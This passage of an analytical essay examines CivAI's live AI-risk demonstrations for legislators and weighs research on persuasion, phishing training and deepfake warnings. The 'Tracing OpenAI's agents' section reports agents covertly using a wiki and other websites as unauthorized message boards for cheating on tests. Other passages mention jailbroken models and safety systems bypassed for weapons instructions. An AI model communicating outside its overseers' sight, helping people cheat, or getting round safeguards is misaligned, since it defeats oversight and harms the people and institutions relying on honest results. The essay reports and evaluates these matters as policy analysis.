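His first position was that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause if they fail to take adequate precautions. He argued this in "I Need a Chatbot That Won't Drive Me Crazy", a Wall Street Journal piece about "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that appear or get worse during long conversations with a chatbot. CivAI calls the problem a race to the bottom. If users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, a company that makes its product less agreeable may lose them to a competitor. Liability would make it more expensive to neglect precautions.

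The main difficulty is showing that chatbots cause the delusions, since people who are already becoming ill may also spend more time talking to a chatbot. A court would face this problem in each case. Columbia University researchers say larger studies are needed to establish causation, according to Columbia Magazine, but their preliminary findings support the theory that agreeable chatbots can reinforce disordered thinking.

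Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, a reply to the comedian John Oliver, objects to the popular account that chatbots drive vulnerable people to harm and companies make no serious effort to prevent it. The objection only partly applies to Hansen's proposal, because a company that took adequate precautions would not be liable. But courts would have to decide what counts as adequate for a very new product.

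A week after the article appeared, Hansen called for an independent US regulator to make sure AI companies prevent catastrophic misuse. He praised the large companies that had built safeguards but expected another developer to release an equally powerful model without them. "We can't rely on the voluntary goodwill of companies to solve this problem," he said in NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025). The Trump administration took the opposite view, that the industry had to remain unencumbered to stay ahead of China.

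Hansen's example raises a second problem. If the careless developer is in China, an American regulator could restrict use of its model in the United States but could not make the developer add safeguards. The proposal works best on companies within US jurisdiction, including the ones Hansen had just praised.

That problem is hardest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In August 2026 CivAI argued for policies to limit the risks of the most powerful ones in a second Wall Street Journal article, "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster". A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban an account or fix a weakness, but it can't do any of this to copies that people have downloaded. Three weeks later CivAI commented in TechCrunch on a company that sells models with the safeguards removed.

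Defenders of open-weight models reply that researchers need them to study how AI works, that hospitals and small firms can run them without sending private data to a technology company, and that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few corporations. American limits might also send users to Chinese models. CivAI itself used an open-weight model, the image generator Stable Diffusion, in its 2024 demonstrations. Its "evil" AI began as GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, so keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't prevent every dangerous modification. The case for restrictions is therefore strongest for models whose misuse could kill many people, and weak for most others.

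CivAI has also become a regular commentator on AI news. Its press page lists two items for September 2025 and 15 for September 2026, including an appearance on NBC's Meet the Press Now under a headline that regulation "couldn't be more urgent". A charity may argue for policies, but legislators who watch the biological-risk demonstration should know beforehand that CivAI now has a public position on how to regulate the models in it.

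### Tracing OpenAI's agents

CivAI also took part in an investigation of real AI behaviour. On 4 September 2026, researchers reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had turned a German-language wiki into a message board for cheating on tests. Five days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) that the agents had used more than ten other websites in the same way, citing six sets of independent investigators and data that its reporters reviewed.

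CivAI says it found several of the new sites. Andrew Yoon, its head of research, told Reuters that the scope of the communications was "somewhat larger than we thought it was". *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (Nolan, 2026) reported a slightly higher count. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (Geo News, 2026).

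Unlike CivAI's briefing demonstrations, such as the blackmail scenario and the voice game, this evidence shows what the agents did when no one had arranged a demonstration. Nobody at CivAI wrote the scenario or chose the options, and several groups working separately found the same pattern. Later that month, CivAI commented in CU Info Security that requiring companies to report such incidents would not be enough to stop them.

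## Do live demonstrations change minds? The evidence and the objections

The direct evidence that CivAI's briefings work comes from people who attended or ran them. After the Sacramento session in May 2025, Assemblymember Lowenthal called it "a wake-up call for policymakers" and told Pluribus News that it showed how far regulation had fallen behind AI. Moore, the Arizona security chief, said many more people now tell him, "Oh wow, I really get it now." Krietzberg, the reporter whom CivAI targeted in 2024, wrote in the Hermiston Herald that "the demo had the desired effect." Hansen told him the demos almost always had a strong emotional impact.

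There is no reason to doubt any of these people, but they are a selected group. The hosts in Sacramento were campaign groups, and Lowenthal, who had volunteered as the target, may already have thought regulation was lagging before the demonstration. Moore was vouching for software he used in his own training. Nobody is known to have surveyed the audiences' beliefs before the demonstrations or six months afterward, or to have put the same questions to similar officials who did not attend.

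Press coverage doesn't fill the gap in the evidence, because most of the recent items are CivAI's comments on the news. Four of the six November 2026 entries on CivAI's press page have headlines about Nvidia's chief executive. The closest the coverage comes to crediting CivAI with influencing legislation is a May 2025 New York Times article in which, according to CivAI's summary, a California lawmaker cited its deepfake demonstration.

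There appears to be no published evaluation of CivAI's briefings. No legislator is known to have credited a briefing for a bill, though a bill analysis or hearing transcript could contain such a credit. The best available evidence comes from experiments on related methods.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021, two political scientists at Purdue University emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators about AI policy (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). They sent six versions at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control version only introduced the think tank behind the emails. The researchers tracked who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

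*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the journal version, reports that emails containing facts raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and emails containing stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two were equally effective. This counts against CivAI's preference for software over papers, because legislators engaged with dry facts about as much as with vivid stories.

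This is only a partial test of live demonstrations, though. A click shows interest, but someone who opened the fact sheet may have learned nothing from it. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released. And reading about Robert Williams is very different from hearing a clone of your own voice say something you never said.

A message can also interest lawmakers without winning their support. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use policy, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. The recipients were lawmakers the researchers had already identified as champions of the subject, so the trials provide little evidence about winning over anyone else. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can even undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

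A briefing might still influence people who weren't there. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research finding that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, their usual cosponsors start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. If lawmakers take cues from whoever knows most, informing one member of a privacy committee could matter as much as informing many other legislators.

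Adam Zelizer, a political scientist interviewed there, has run experiments in a Southern state legislature that provided information about bills at random to see whether legislators changed their positions. CivAI could copy the design by drawing lots to decide which offices get a briefing first, then comparing the bills those offices cosponsor with the bills cosponsored by offices still waiting.

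### Making a distant risk feel close

The experiment closest to CivAI's idea appeared in October 2026. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people care more about a remote risk after imagining it in their own lives. Participants filled in a form about themselves, and an AI system used their answers to write the opening of a story. In one story, cuts to training grants meant the participant had to wait 14 months for an appointment with a specialist. Participants then continued their stories, and the system suggested a few more words whenever they paused.

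A second group read an expert-written story instead, and a third used the same system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers ran the experiment once on science funding, with 1,007 American adults, and once on cyberattacks against satellites, with 894 participants. They measured how close the risk felt to participants and how much they supported policies to address it.

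The table gives the effects of the personalised story in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 64% of it.

| Effect of the personalised story | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
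| Policy support, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

The personalised story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount. This is encouraging for CivAI's practice of making the viewer the target, because the story was compared with a decent written account. Policy support rose substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is a less polarising subject. They had also replaced two questions about policy with seven more sensitive ones, so better measurement may account for some of the difference.

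The science experiment is also a weaker test than the satellite experiment because it compared stories about different events. Its expert story was about a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer, while the other was about a delayed appointment. The satellite experiment compared two accounts of the same kind of attack.

Prior knowledge also mattered in the science experiment, where the effect on policy support was close to zero among the half of participants who were more familiar with the subject. If the same is true of AI, a briefing should have the most effect on legislators who know little about it. But they may not be the ones their colleagues follow on AI bills, and they may be harder to reach. In the Purdue study, legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more with the emails, although states that had not yet legislated on AI also engaged more.

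Neither experiment was about the dangers of AI, and the participants were ordinary adults imagining an event, whereas CivAI's audiences watch a real capability. AI regulation has also become a partisan fight in Washington, so the weak result on science funding is a more sensible guide to how a briefing affects policy views than the strong result on satellites.

### What phishing training does to behaviour

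CivAI also has the practical aim of stopping election officials and office staff from falling for fraud. Researchers have measured this far more thoroughly than anything else in its work, and the results are discouraging.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the health system of the University of California, San Diego, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. The health system randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, while in the fifth they saw only an error message. Across ten different emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the fifth.

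The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. A trainer who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall sharply even if the training had no effect. For the same reason, officials who do better in a second exercise haven't necessarily learned anything from the first.

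CivAI could fairly reply that an audience watching a presenter clone a colleague's voice is paying attention, whereas more than half of the training sessions in San Diego ended within ten seconds and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Among employees who finished the training, the interactive kind reduced later clicks by 19%, but Ho and colleagues warn that people who finish may be more careful anyway.

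People who pay attention during a demonstration may also still forget the lesson. Ho and colleagues review one earlier study in which the benefit of a single session was gone after a month, and another in which emails that merely warned employees of consequences for failing again worked as well as training. If most of the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists, an office could get much of it from a monthly email, which costs almost nothing.

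### Whether warnings breed distrust

No published critic seems to have aimed the objections that follow at CivAI by name. They apply to demonstrations and warnings in general.

People who learn that anyone can fake a recording may stop believing real ones. A dishonest politician can then dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports evidence from several studies that politicians can gain support by falsely calling real scandals fake.

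*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments from 2020 that tested the first half of this worry. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a two-sentence warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

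The warning raised viewers' belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale among those who watched the deepfake, and by 0.73 points among those who watched the real video. It made viewers more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

The second experiment used a real 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". The 1,925 participants knew his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also reduced by 14 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so an accurate warning about deepfakes misled some people about his record.

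A CivAI briefing differs in length and content from the warning that Ternovski and colleagues tested, and they caution against applying their result to every kind of information about deepfakes. They placed their warning directly above the video, and it informed people that fakes exist but included no advice on what to do about them. Better teaching may be more effective. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes.

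Even a general warning can help when the threat is real and immediate. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning gave some protection to participants who saw it before talking to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Everyone in that experiment faced a real attempt at persuasion, whereas the harm in the Romney experiment came from warning people about a genuine video.

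Training people to spot fakes won't stay useful for long. In February 2026 CivAI itself said that within a year it might be impossible to recognise an AI video from its content alone. Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures*, a checklist for elections, advises against "spot-the-deepfake" messages because they may promote unhealthy suspicion. It recommends telling voters to rely on real news sites and election offices, and officials to agree on ways to verify requests.

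The Arizona team that phoned the deputy assistant did this, and a phone call confirms a genuine message as readily as it exposes a fake. The objection is strong against a demonstration that leaves the audience amazed at how real everything looks, but much weaker against one that ends by teaching them how to check whether a message is real.

### How much AI adds to older methods

A demonstration can't show how often an attack happens or how much AI adds to older methods. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from 2020 with 5,724 respondents. Deepfake videos made people think worse of the person targeted, but only about as much as other fake news and negative campaign ads did. The researchers found "little evidence that deepfake videos have a unique ability to fool voters".

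The technology has improved a great deal since these experiments, so they are weak evidence of how convincing a fake can be now. They are better evidence of why people believe fakes. Participants were more willing to doubt a scandal when it hurt their own party, regardless of the evidence for it, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand.

Hansen would answer that famous politicians are the wrong people to focus on. He told Krietzberg that a big part of the story would be "the deepfake of whatever random woman that you know". This is the best reply to the objection, because a campaign could always pay a few hundred dollars for a video editor, but a teenager who wanted to humiliate a classmate usually couldn't. AI therefore changes a great deal for victims like that classmate. This is also a reason to show legislators figures on such cases alongside the demonstration.

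Without the figures, a demonstration mostly adds alarm, and many people are already worried. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI-made fake content.

### Risks that are hard to demonstrate

Vivid demonstrations could worsen an existing imbalance in how the public understands AI. According to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), public attention to generative AI has grown, but people often don't understand that many of the most harmful effects come from predictive and scoring systems in public decision-making. Those effects are less visible and so harder to demonstrate. A presenter can clone a voice in a minute and everyone in the room can judge the result, but nobody can tell from a single case that an algorithm wrongly flags one benefits claimant in fifty.

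CivAI's surveillance work partly corrects it, because a profile assembled from purchased data is much closer to a scoring system than a fake photo is. The Robert Williams email suggests that harm from automated decisions can hold a legislator's attention if the victim is named. CivAI could let legislators enter their own details into a mock benefits or parole system and see their scores. Making the scores accurate would be hard, since agencies and their suppliers often keep the real formulas secret.

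### Whether demonstrations teach misuse

CivAI's usual defence is that it only shows what is already public. This is convincing for the Deepfake Sandbox, since anyone who wants a fake photo can find an image generator. It is less convincing for the full attack software, whose single interface would save a fraudster the work of combining the tools.

CivAI therefore keeps that software and its biological-risk demonstration private. In April 2026, a Department of Homeland Security research centre also used a closed session to demonstrate AI models without safeguards to members of Congress and their staff, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). Keeping demonstrations private avoids most of the danger, but it also excludes independent specialists who could tell legislators whether a demonstration is exaggerated.

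### Education or advocacy

Donors who worry about AI pay for much of this work, so a free lesson may be a form of lobbying. Some organisations are open about this. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought teams from 14 universities to a House office building on 24 February 2025, where Representative Bill Foster and congressional staff tried tools that designed viruses and faked audio. In *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), the group said it was confident that the event would "help motivate Congress to pass legislation".

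A cloned voice is just as accurate whoever paid for it, but an accurate demonstration can still be slanted. CivAI's founders say they pitched no policies at the time, but Lowenthal left the Sacramento session talking about the "urgent need for action". An hour of watching AI do harm favours regulation even if the presenter never mentions a bill, because nobody demonstrates the downsides of regulating. AI companies' product demonstrations have the opposite slant, and legislators see plenty of those too.

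Seeing two slanted presentations doesn't necessarily give people a balanced view. CivAI could provide more balance by inviting someone who opposes new AI laws to choose some of the demonstrations and question the presenter in front of the audience.
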